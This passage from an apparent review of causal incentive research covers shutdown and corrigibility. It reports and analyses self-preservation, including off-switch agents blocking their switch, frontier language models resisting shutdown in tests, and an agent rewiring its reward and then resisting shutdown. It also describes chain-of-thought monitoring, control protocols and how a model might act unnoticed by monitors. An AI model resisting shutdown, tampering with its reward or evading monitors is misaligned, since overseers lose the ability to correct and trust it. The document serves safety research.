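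To record such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a companion variable, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The cheese's mechanism is the probability that it is on the right, and the mechanism of the mouse's move is the mouse's policy. To test whether one mechanism affects another, the experimenter varies the first, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the second changes.

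In the off-switch example, the agent blocks the switch because the overseer presses with probability 0.3. If she pressed with probability 0.05, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9.5 and blocking it 9, so an agent that learned of the change would stop blocking. Its policy therefore responds to how often she presses. Two more experiments find the decision and utility nodes:

- To find a decision, the experimenter disconnects a variable from everything it affects. If *action* no longer changes anything, the agent has no reason to respond to the overseer's habits or to the payoff. A variable that adapts only while it has effects is a decision.
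- To find a utility, the experimenter disconnects a variable from its effects and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in how that variable works. If stopping no longer affects the payoff, the agent ignores how often the overseer presses, so *stopped* matters to it only as a means. The agent does respond to changes in the payoff itself, which has no further effects, so the payoff is a utility.

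Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents choose optimally after every change, and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule. To apply the procedure to a real machine, a tester would have to change what the off switch does, let the system learn about the change, measure its new policy, and repeat this for the other variables. This is most practical in a software simulation.

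The procedure also assumes that the decisions and utilities of different agents form separate groups. This rules out CIRL, in which a human and a robot share one utility. Applied to CIRL, the procedure assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent, so anyone studying corrigibility would lose the distinction between the overseer and the system she oversees.

Whether the test finds an agent also depends on how much of the system the tester includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually is not, because the policy no longer adapts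 after training. A frozen policy that blocks its off switch would therefore keep blocking it even if the overseer stopped pressing, so the test would find no agent in the policy even though the overseer could not stop the machine.

#### Diagrams that gave the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues also applied the method to earlier diagrams, including the group's own. One of these represented a proposal to score a recommender on the clicks that a model predicts from a user's original opinions. The graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions in that diagram.

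In practice, though, developers usually fit such a model to the clicks of past users. If posts changed people's opinions differently, those clicks would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, a system that adapts to how posts change opinions is influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way. *Agent Incentives* probably assumes the predictions are computed in another way that breaks this connection, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

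Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They concluded that analysts can trust it only when the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of the other mechanisms. This is more serious than a missing arrow, because an analyst could draw every ordinary arrow correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Christiano had privately raised the actor-critic example in 2019, in which the actor controls the state although the criterion gives no incentive on it. Kenton and colleagues traced that error to a diagram that did not treat the actor as an agent. Their method identifies two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply. A coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent gives the expected incentive on the state.

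The choice of variables affects even the labels. If an analyst of the off-switch agent leaves out the payoff, the procedure will label *stopped* as a utility, as though the agent valued running for its own sake. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues object that the same causal model can contain an agent when the analyst includes the mechanisms as variables and no agent when the analyst leaves them out, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. They instead measure the degree of goal-directedness by how well one can predict a system's behaviour from the assumption that it pursues some goal.

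### Testing what a system intends

Once an analyst knows where the decisions are, she still needs to know what the agent intends by them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If her car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

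The off-switch agent expects 9 from blocking its switch. It would expect 10 from leaving the switch alone if that also guaranteed that it would keep running, so it blocks the switch with the intention of running to the end. The definition also applies to particular runs. When the overseer presses the switch, the agent intentionally causes itself to keep running. When she doesn't, it would have kept running anyway, so it does not intentionally cause this.

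This definition uses the agent's beliefs and utility, which a tester usually cannot see, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version. The tester guarantees an outcome, makes sure the system knows, and watches whether its behaviour changes. For the off-switch agent, the tester would guarantee that it can finish its job even if someone presses the switch. If it then stops blocking the switch, it had been blocking in order to finish the job. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every such change and switches policy only when that strictly increases its utility.

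They first applied the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

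Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by changing the prompt.

| What GPT-4 did first | What the testers added | What GPT-4 did next | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not treat himself | an ambulance is on its way | advised him to chew an aspirin | it intended him to get help |
| hinted at a yellow fruit, after an instruction to make the user say "banana" | the user suggests a banana | stopped hinting | it intended him to say "banana" |
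| the same | the user suggests an apple | went on hinting | it did not intend him to say "apple" |
| translated French instructions for making an explosive | the user already knows how to make it | refused to translate | it intended him to learn how to make it |

In another exchange, the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then, once he had said it, towards "banana". This is what one would expect if getting him to say "monkey" were an instrumental goal.

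These demonstrations use one exchange per prompt and don't measure success rates over many trials. A language model can also change its answer after a small change in wording, and the test would count that as evidence of intention. To limit this, Ward and colleagues counted only changes in meaning, but the explosive example shows that this isn't enough. They offer two explanations that fit the same behaviour. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach him. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

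Testing a model's attitude to shutdown in this way would raise the same ambiguity. Telling the model that nobody can stop it guarantees the outcome, but it also mentions shutdown, and the mention alone might change the model's behavior.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Incentive analysis normally assumes that an agent does everything it can for its objective. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models do this. They compared a model's score on a task with the score it would get if it fully used its abilities:

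goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

In one task, the model is asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower averaging 15 cm. If a model can judge heights well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that judges heights poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its judgement allows.

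To find the full-ability score, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder who made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In a second task, the model arranged blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these.

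The evaluation covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tallest-tower and combined tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall is uncertain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

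The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but left it far below its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that includes it. The results don't show whether a low-scoring model lacks motivation or is pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out because the models often invented the environment's replies.

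Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, which a graph cannot show, but it differs from the strength of an incentive to control a particular variable. The evaluation measured how hard a model worked on the task in its prompt, not what it would give up to keep running. Still, it suggests one reason an incentive analysis could wrongly predict resistance to shutdown. A model might leave its off switch alone, even when disabling it would serve its goal, for the same reason that it doesn't measure a block twice, which is that it doesn't fully use its abilities to pursue the goal. An overseer could not rely on this, because developers have good commercial reasons to train models that use their full abilities.

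*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. The researchers first checked that their agent had the necessary abilities, then altered its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The intention test could therefore mistake a reaction to such a cue for a change of plan. The researchers also used probes, simple programs that try to read specified information from a model's internal activity, to test whether that activity contained facts about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

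### What a robust agent must have learned

If a capable agent must contain a causal model, an analyst might be able to obtain the diagram from the agent instead of drawing it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind for an agent that is moved into altered versions of its environment. An alteration may fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant, or do either with some probability. If the agent has the best policy for every such alteration, then in almost every environment an analyst can use its policies to work out the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. The exceptions are environments in which a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out exactly.

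The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. A variant of the off-switch example, in which the agent has no switch to block, shows the idea. The agent only guesses whether the overseer will press, and gets 1 for a correct guess. She presses with probability 0.3, so it guesses that she won't. A tester now forces a press in a fraction *r* of the runs and lets the agent know *r*. The probability of a press becomes

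*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3,

which reaches one half when *r* = 2/7. The agent's guess changes at that point, and a tester who has never watched the overseer can work backwards from 2/7 to 0.3.

The tester can find the arrows in a similar way. If the agent changes its guess when she forces a fault in the job, the fault affects the overseer's decision. Suppose there is also a lamp that lights up after each press. Forcing the lamp on does not change the guess, because the lamp does not cause presses. An agent that had learned only that the lamp and the presses go together would guess wrongly.

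Richens and Everitt extended the theorem to agents that are nearly optimal. When an agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. The recovered graph may also miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, they recovered the models from the agents' choices and measured how the errors depended on the shortfall.

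The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. No variable then lies between the decision and the utility, so the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on anything except the utility itself. The theorem covers the agent that guesses whether the overseer will press, but not the cases that matter most for shutdown. An agent that can block the switch falls outside it, because blocking changes *stopped*, which changes the payoff.

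Later work addresses such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two co-authors, considers agents that act repeatedly on their environment. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions, and that one can recover this model from the agent's policy. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, judging by its title, extends the 2024 theorem to decisions that act through the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also seeks theorems about what robust decision-making requires.

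#### What an analyst could do with the model

An analyst could use the 2025 result to recover the off-switch agent's own estimates of how likely it is to stop if it blocks the switch and if it leaves the switch alone. If the estimates differed, the agent would have learned that it can affect its switch, even if its designers had left the arrow for that effect out of their diagram. This would partly answer the objection that the diagrams only restate what someone drew into them.

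The analyst would still need to know which variables have arrows into the utility node. Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known. Testing an agent that can pursue any goal it is given reveals how it expects the world to work, but not which goal it will pursue when nobody is testing it. A trained agent's objective was already the weak point of the 2019 diagrams.

She would also need to test the agent under a very large set of alterations to the overseer, the switch and the job. Anyone who could make all these alterations could learn how the three affect one another without the agent's help. The theorem is more useful if she can describe the alterations to the agent instead of carrying them out, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4. Her conclusions then depend on whether the agent responds to a described alteration as it would to a real one.

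### Carey's reasons for doubt

Carey's thesis considers whether the 2024 theorem makes incentive concepts practical. Only a handful of later papers had used them in experiments, and Carey thought one reason was that people rarely know enough about a system to apply the criteria. To keep a recommender from manipulating its users, for example, designers need either the system's own model of how it changes users' preferences or data on how those preferences would develop without it. Most advanced AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive to collect.

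The theorem suggests that trained systems might have a causal model of their environment anyway, but Carey points out that real systems respond badly to some changes in that environment, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have one. Ward and colleagues had cited the theorem to support the view that GPT-4 acts on an approximately correct causal model. That argument works only if GPT-4 stays close to optimal under a wide range of changes, and Ward and colleagues said it was unclear how far this is true of language models.

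For shutdown, the important gaps in an agent's model are likely to be in unfamiliar situations. An agent may have learned exactly how its work affects its reward but have no settled expectation about what happens if someone cuts its power, because this never happened in training. An analyst who recovered its model would then find nothing reliable about the switch. If the agent learned how the switch works after deployment, the analysis would be out of date.

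Carey notes that even when a network has the relevant knowledge, that knowledge is often spread across thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and people cannot easily read or change it. Engineers would need to edit the agent's model to make the agent ignore one causal route, and a theorem that the model can be recovered from behaviour doesn't give them a way to do that. Carey adds that a system redesigned to remove an incentive may perform worse than the original, which would discourage developers from using it.

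He recommended testing whether advanced agents really have causal models, as researchers had begun to do with networks that play chess and Othello, and finding the best ways to extract those models. The probes in the 2026 evaluation are a step in this direction, since they test for goal-relevant information in an agent's internal activity. No published study appears to have extracted a full causal influence diagram from a language model agent and measured the agent's incentive to control its own shutdown.

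### The same experiments, different incentives

Carey's other difficulty would remain even with better extraction. His definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives all rely on cross-world queries, which are questions about combinations of events that can never occur. The 2024 theorem shows only that agents learn to predict the results of interventions, and Carey saw less reason to expect them to know the answers to cross-world queries.

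No experiment can distinguish the two overseers. The steady one presses the switch when a random number is below 0.3, whatever the agent does. The reactive one follows the same rule if the agent leaves the switch alone, but presses when the number is above 0.7 if the agent blocks the switch.

The agent never changes the steady overseer's decision, but in 60% of runs the reactive overseer would have decided differently if the agent had acted differently. An impact incentive depends on comparing what the overseer decided with what it would have decided in the same run, so experiments alone cannot show whether the agent influences its overseer in individual runs.

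The size of an instrumental control incentive can depend on it too. Suppose the agent loses 2 whenever it keeps running after a press. Blocking is now worth 9 − 0.3 × 2 = 8.4, still more than the 7 it gets for leaving the switch alone. To measure the incentive on *stopped*, an analyst assumes that the agent blocks the switch and the overseer reacts, but she gives *stopped* the value it would have had without blocking. The agent then stops whenever the random number is below 0.3.

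| Random number | Share of runs | Utility with the steady overseer | Utility with the reactive overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 30% | −1 | −1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 40% | 9 | 9 |
| above 0.7 | 30% | 9 | 7 |
| average | | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The reactive overseer presses in the runs above 0.7, where the agent keeps running and loses 2. Control of *stopped* is therefore worth 8.4 − 6.0 = 2.4 to the agent with the steady overseer and 8.4 − 5.4 = 3.0 with the reactive one, although every experiment gives the same results for both overseers. A path-specific objective would score blocking at 6.0 or 5.4, and its designers would have no evidence for choosing between them. The choice doesn't matter here because both scores are below 7, but it could if the scores were closer.

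Carey thought the problem was less serious for graphical criteria, which only have to determine whether an incentive is possible. He concluded that to measure an incentive from realistic data, researchers must either assume that certain variables are independent or find definitions that are easier to test. The independence assumption would have to rule out one of the two overseers in advance.

The intention test that Ward and colleagues ran on GPT-4 avoids cross-world queries, as do the 2023 conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. Telling the model that an ambulance is coming is an ordinary intervention, because it sets the outcome to the same value in every run. Their formal definition of intention, however, requires holding an outcome at the value it would have had under the agent's original policy, and only for some values of the background variables, which a tester usually cannot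 observe.

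## 2021–2026: Who has used the results

A paper can cite causal incentive research without using it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), for example, cites the graphical criteria for response incentives and instrumental control incentives, but describes that analysis as "descriptive". The researchers instead design a mechanism to install in the software that runs a personal AI agent, then measure whether it changes the agent's behaviour. Their paper adds to the citation count of *Agent Incentives*, but they would have built the same mechanism without it.

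It is more informative to look at which definitions, diagrams or methods people outside the group took from the research, and how they used them.

### What other researchers took

In their 2021 review, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues found it encouraging that several other research groups had adopted the diagrams. They listed three uses: an explanation of uninfluenceable reward learning, a framework for making agents indifferent to human intervention, and an analysis of whether an "unambitious" agent has a reason to break out of its box.

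The third use comes from Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, who took the diagram and the style of argument from causal incentive research. They were not entirely outsiders, since Hutter had also co-written the 2019 paper on reward tampering. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about reward within the current episode. Its actions can still affect the outside world, because the operator may act on what she learned after she leaves. But no path leads from the outside world back to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by influencing what happens there.

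Holtman drew on this research more than any other outsider. He used both the diagrams and the method of cutting paths to design the agents in *Counterfactual Planning*.

Later work has mostly used the definitions. Carey's 2024 thesis cites two groups, Micah Carroll and colleagues and Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, that proposed using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation. For Carroll and colleagues, whether an AI system manipulates someone also depends on its intent, how covert its influence is and whether it does harm, so the concept from *Agent Incentives* covers only part of their account. Carey also cites a proposal by Lee Sharkey and colleagues to use incentive concepts in safety audits, and work by Jørgensen and colleagues that starts from SCIMs to study unfairness that a system has an incentive to produce.

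Carey's two examples of machine learning experiments that apply the ideas are the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues and the intention tests that Ward and colleagues ran on language models. Members of the group wrote both papers. By mid-2024, then, outsiders had mostly borrowed concepts and diagrams, and the group had run the experiments itself.

The clearest practical use by outsiders came a year later. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), which acknowledges funding for a graduate school at the Korean university KAIST, describes a technique for agents that run on language models. It has three steps:

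1. The language model draws a causal influence diagram of the task it has received.
2. It consults the diagram as it acts, to anticipate harmful outcomes.
3. It revises the diagram in light of what happens.

The researchers tested this on agents that run code and agents that operate a mobile phone, and reported that it made both safer. The technique uses the notation but does not need the theorems, because nobody checks whether the graph rules out an incentive. The model uses the diagram as a structured note to keep track of what its actions might cause. The agent now draws the diagram itself to avoid doing harm, whereas in 2019 a person drew it to find out what an agent might gain by misbehaving. An agent that wanted to resist its overseer could also use an accurate diagram to do so.

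Two researchers have used shutdown instructability in work on corrigibility itself. Hudson measured his proposal against its three conditions, and Nayebi applied its guarantee in a proof. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* also includes an entry that argues for the concept. The entry compares an incautious agent to someone juggling dynamite, because stopping the juggler causes the disaster. The prize shows that the judges valued the idea, not that anyone built on it.

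| Who | What they took | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter | diagram | argued that a boxed agent has no reason to get out |
| Holtman | diagram and path-cutting | designed agents with a stop button |
| Carroll and colleagues; Ashton and Franklin | definition | described manipulation |
| Sharkey and colleagues | concepts | proposed safety audits |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | SCIMs | studied unfairness |
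| *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* | diagram | prompted language model agents |
| Hudson; Nayebi | shutdown instructability | judged or proved properties of their own designs |

The table is not exhaustive and omits a few borderline cases. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on economic modelling, discusses SCIMs and their extension to games as part of the AI research it draws on. Few of these uses involve the graphical criteria, which took the group the most effort to prove, and nobody listed in the table used them to decide whether to deploy a system.

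#### PyCID

In 2021 James Fox, Everitt, Carey and three co-authors released PyCID, a Python library that makes the group's criteria easy to apply. The user enters a diagram's nodes and arrows and, if known, its probabilities and payoffs. PyCID can then find the optimal policy, simulate interventions, and report which variables the graph allows an incentive on. For diagrams with several agents, it also computes Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Everitt and colleagues made tutorials that run in a web browser, so people can try PyCID without installing anything.

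For the off-switch example, a user would enter four nodes, the 0.3 chance of a press, and the payoffs. The hard part is deciding which nodes and arrows to enter, and software can't do that.

There is little evidence that outsiders use PyCID. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* cites it. Most other work on corrigibility does not need it, because the diagrams are small enough to analyse by hand.

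### Carey's assessment

Carey ended his thesis by judging it against its three goals. He counted the first, a more precise and organised way to talk about safety problems, as a success, citing the work of Farquhar and colleagues, who had brought several separate safety concerns and remedies under one description. On the second, openings for further theory, he pointed to later papers on unfairness and deception. He called the third, applying the research to the design of safe AI, a partial success "at this stage". He wrote that few works had tried to turn the theory into practical specifications and that nobody yet knew how successful they would be.

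Carey co-founded the group and was defending a doctorate, so he had good reason to present its influence favourably. His doubts about the third goal are therefore more credible than his confidence about the first. The first goal is also easier to meet, because a group can organise its own field without anyone else adopting the scheme.

He illustrated his advice to start from safety problems with the task of getting AI systems to explain their decisions. A researcher could start with response incentives, which show which observations and internal weights would influence an optimal agent's decision. She would then need to know how much each one matters, which response incentives don't show, and whether the system can report its reasons at all, which has little to do with incentives. On this view, the formalism is a useful first step, but the problem mostly needs other tools.

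### A small group with other interests

The group's structure also limited what it could do. In its 2021 replies to Christiano, the group had already mentioned that its projects had to fit within people's doctorates. Carey's career is typical. According to his CV, he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute until July 2022, began his doctorate in 2020, and spent four months of 2022 as an intern at DeepMind. His thesis consists largely of three stand-alone papers, and it gives as much space to shutdown as to a proof about what information a decision maker can ignore. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

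Carey and colleagues listed the group's thirteen members in their 2023 tutorial. Only Everitt and Jon Richens worked at Google DeepMind, and the other eleven were at universities in Oxford, London, New York and Barcelona. A group like this can produce theory with few resources, but it has little access to the large models that companies train and no say in their training.

The Causal Incentives Working Group also had broad interests. An April 2025 copy of its website lists twenty papers, including work on fairness, harm, deception, decision theory and games with several players. Only two are mainly about interrupting an agent or shutting it down. Five of the papers are from 2021, four from 2022, six from 2023 and two from 2024. The drop in 2024 is partly because the list was not kept up to date, since it omits *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which members of the group published that year.

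#### Inside Google DeepMind

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called causal incentives a long-running stream of research in their team. They did not include it among their three "big bets": helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. They said they did much of the causal work with outside collaborators.

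They also wrote that the research continued to inform safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as process supervision, in which people reward the steps an AI system takes as well as its results. They thought it could help design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team had previously favoured conceptual approaches and avoided the day-to-day problems of Gemini, Google's main model, but now concentrates on getting safety methods into production. Causal research still has a section, but it is a single paragraph about agency. It mentions the evaluations of goal-directedness and the theorem that generally competent agents must learn world models. The aim is now to develop a theory of "behavioural interpretability", which means inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from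 experiments, and to build tools based on that theory. The paragraph does not mention shutdown, influence diagrams or graphical criteria.

The research continued at DeepMind until at least July 2026, but its subject changed. In 2021 it mainly produced rules for reading a diagram, and it now focuses on what experiments can reveal about a trained system. This change is a reasonable response to the criticism that someone has to draw the diagram first, but it leaves no obvious place in the company for the original work on shutdown.

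### Other routes to corrigibility

Few researchers work on corrigibility, so even a theory that all of them had adopted would have few users. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counted six research agendas that could help make AI systems accept correction, compared with 29 for goals that generalise badly outside training and 26 for the danger that a very capable system could fool its supervisors. Some agendas count towards several problems. Most researchers who do work on corrigibility have started from ideas outside causal incentive research.

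#### Agents without a preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from an agent's preferences. His version of the shutdown problem, as Thorstad presents it, requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

He proposes that the agent should have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra pound, but someone who has no preference between a career in music and one in law may still have none after the law firm adds a pound. Utility indifference requires designers to balance the payoffs of running and stopping exactly, whereas a lack of preference persists despite small errors.

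The agent does have preferences between runs of the same length. To compare two actions, it looks at what each would earn in runs of each length and ignores how likely each length is. In the off-switch example, assume that every action leaves at least a tiny chance of being stopped:

| Action | Utility if stopped early | Utility if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 10 |
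| Block the switch | −1 | 9 |
| Work faster, cutting the switch's power | 1 | 11 |

Blocking the switch is worse in both columns, so the agent doesn't block it. The ordinary agent had a reason to, since blocking gave it a better chance of running to the end, but that benefit no longer counts. However, the faster method is better in both columns, so the agent chooses it and disables its switch as a side effect. Utility indifference and path-specific objectives have the same gap. Designers would have to protect the switch in some other way or penalise the damage in the agent's ordinary goals.

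Thornley and four co-authors have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave like this. Their reward function gives a smaller reward each time the agent repeats the same run length, so the agent learns to vary how long it runs while pursuing its goal well at every length. Unlike the 2023 work on shutdown instructability, this is a training method with experimental results. However, the agents are about as simple as those in the 2021 interruption experiments, and rewarding varied run lengths in a grid world may not produce the same gap in a large model's preferences.

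Thorstad changes the problem in three ways. He requires good behaviour only in specified circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. He replaces the button with any request to shut down. He also lets the agent cause such requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. This last change brings him closer to Carey and Everitt, whose overseer needs an agent that tells her when something is wrong.

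#### A limit on ordinary reward maximisers

Nayebi showed that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five of the 2015 demands. His proof depends on an agent that can rewrite its reward. The agent can shut down and receive 0 forever. It can also rewire itself and from then on receive a constant reward more than twice as large as any normal one.

Suppose normal rewards are at most 10 a step, the constant reward after rewiring is 21, and each later step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Working normally for ever is worth at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the agent rewires itself and earns nothing on that first step, the later rewards are worth 0.9 × 21 / (1 − 0.9) = 189. The agent therefore rewires itself, and it will resist any shutdown that would end those rewards. Nayebi also extends the result to environments where the next state depends on the whole history.

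The damaging action changes the reward function and, through it, the reward, as the sign-flipping squares do in the 2019 grid. Nayebi's theorem proves that the agent will tamper under stated payoffs, whereas the graphical criterion shows only that it might.

In his 2026 workshop paper, Nayebi presents corrigibility as a neutral target that avoids having to encode all of human morality. Max Harms goes further. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only objective. He argues that earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, which gave the system a reason to resist. His proposal avoids the conflict between accepting shutdown and doing normal work, which made the 2015 problem hard, because the system works only to serve the people who direct it. The proposal would need a training signal for corrigibility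 that a capable system could not satisfy just by appearing corrigible.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models have produced evidence of shutdown resistance. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, reports the tests on thirteen models that Thorstad describes. The title gives their explanation, that a model resists because it has been told to finish a task. Soares and colleagues predicted this instrumental reasoning, but it does not establish that any model values its own survival.

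Researchers at Google DeepMind think unclear instructions explain at least some cases of apparent self-preservation. Shah and Farquhar report that the team investigated such behaviour and traced it to ambiguous instructions. They treat this as an example of model forensics, the investigation of suspicious behaviour to find out whether a bad motive caused it. On this reading, a model given one instruction to solve problems and another implying it may be stopped has to guess which matters more to its user.

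The evidence that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance is stronger for some models than for others. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated it in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted occasionally when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain that, though a model can also misread a clear instruction.

A causal influence diagram would help state the dispute but not settle it. If the model resists in order to finish its problems, a path runs from *action* through *stopped* and the number of problems solved to *utility*. If it values running for its own sake, an arrow also runs directly from *stopped* to *utility*. A tester could distinguish these cases by telling the model that another program will solve the remaining problems. A model that only wants the problems solved would then have no reason to resist. Ward and colleagues applied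 this intention test to GPT-4, and it has the same weakness.

The test also can't distinguish a model that misunderstands its user from one that understands her but puts the task first. Both have the same path and would stop resisting once someone else took over the work. Neither is obedient under Carey and Everitt's definition, because both fail to shut down when asked. The remedy may differ, however, since a better prompt would fix the first model but perhaps not the second.

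One maths task is a narrow basis for conclusions about deployed agents. According to its subtitle, *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any trajectory, the record of an agent's steps on a task, into a shutdown evaluation. This could show whether resistance to shutdown depends on the kind of work an agent is doing. Like the earlier experiments, it doesn't need a diagram, because testers can request shutdown and observe what happens.

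### What the laboratories rely on

Google DeepMind would be the most likely company to use incentive diagrams, because several people who developed them work there. Its main plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has thirty authors, five of whom (Everitt, Farquhar, Kenton, Krakovna and Legg) had co-written causal incentive papers. The plan proposes two defences against a system with the wrong goals. Developers should first train the model well, using human supervision assisted by other AI systems, and then monitor it and restrict its access in case the training failed. Neither defence requires showing that a model has no incentive to misbehave.

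The company's practice in 2026 follows the same pattern. Shah and Farquhar describe four main supports:

- **Capability tests.** The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, calls for stronger precautions as models reach certain levels of ability. Its risk assessments include tests of whether a model can reason its way to hidden goals and act without being noticed.
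- **Reading the model's reasoning.** Many models write out a chain of thought before answering. The team argues that a model needs this for difficult tasks, so a monitor that reads it should find signs of a harmful plan.
- **Control.** If developers lose the ability to read the reasoning, the team expects to rely on monitoring and containing systems that may be hostile.
- **Realistic traps.** The team gives models opportunities for sabotage taken from real deployments, and checks whether they take them.

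These methods replace the main question of incentive analysis. In the off-switch example, Everitt and Carey would ask whether the agent gains by blocking the switch. A capability tester checks whether it could block the switch unnoticed, and a monitor watches for it doing so. Developers don't know their models' objectives, and both methods can be used without that knowledge.

Testing a model and reading its written reasoning both have gaps that an incentive argument would not. If a model can block the switch unnoticed, a tester learns little about it and would want to know whether it has a reason to do so. Shah and Farquhar also accept that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it. The choice between 7 and 9 is easy, so a model might block a simple off switch without writing anything revealing.

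Companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and developers use such texts in training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both address human oversight in ordinary prose, and neither appears to use causal influence diagrams. A rule against resisting shutdown expresses what designers want, but it doesn't identify what a model would gain by breaking it.

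Safety cases come closest to the kind of argument the diagrams could support. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
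2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate occasional errors.

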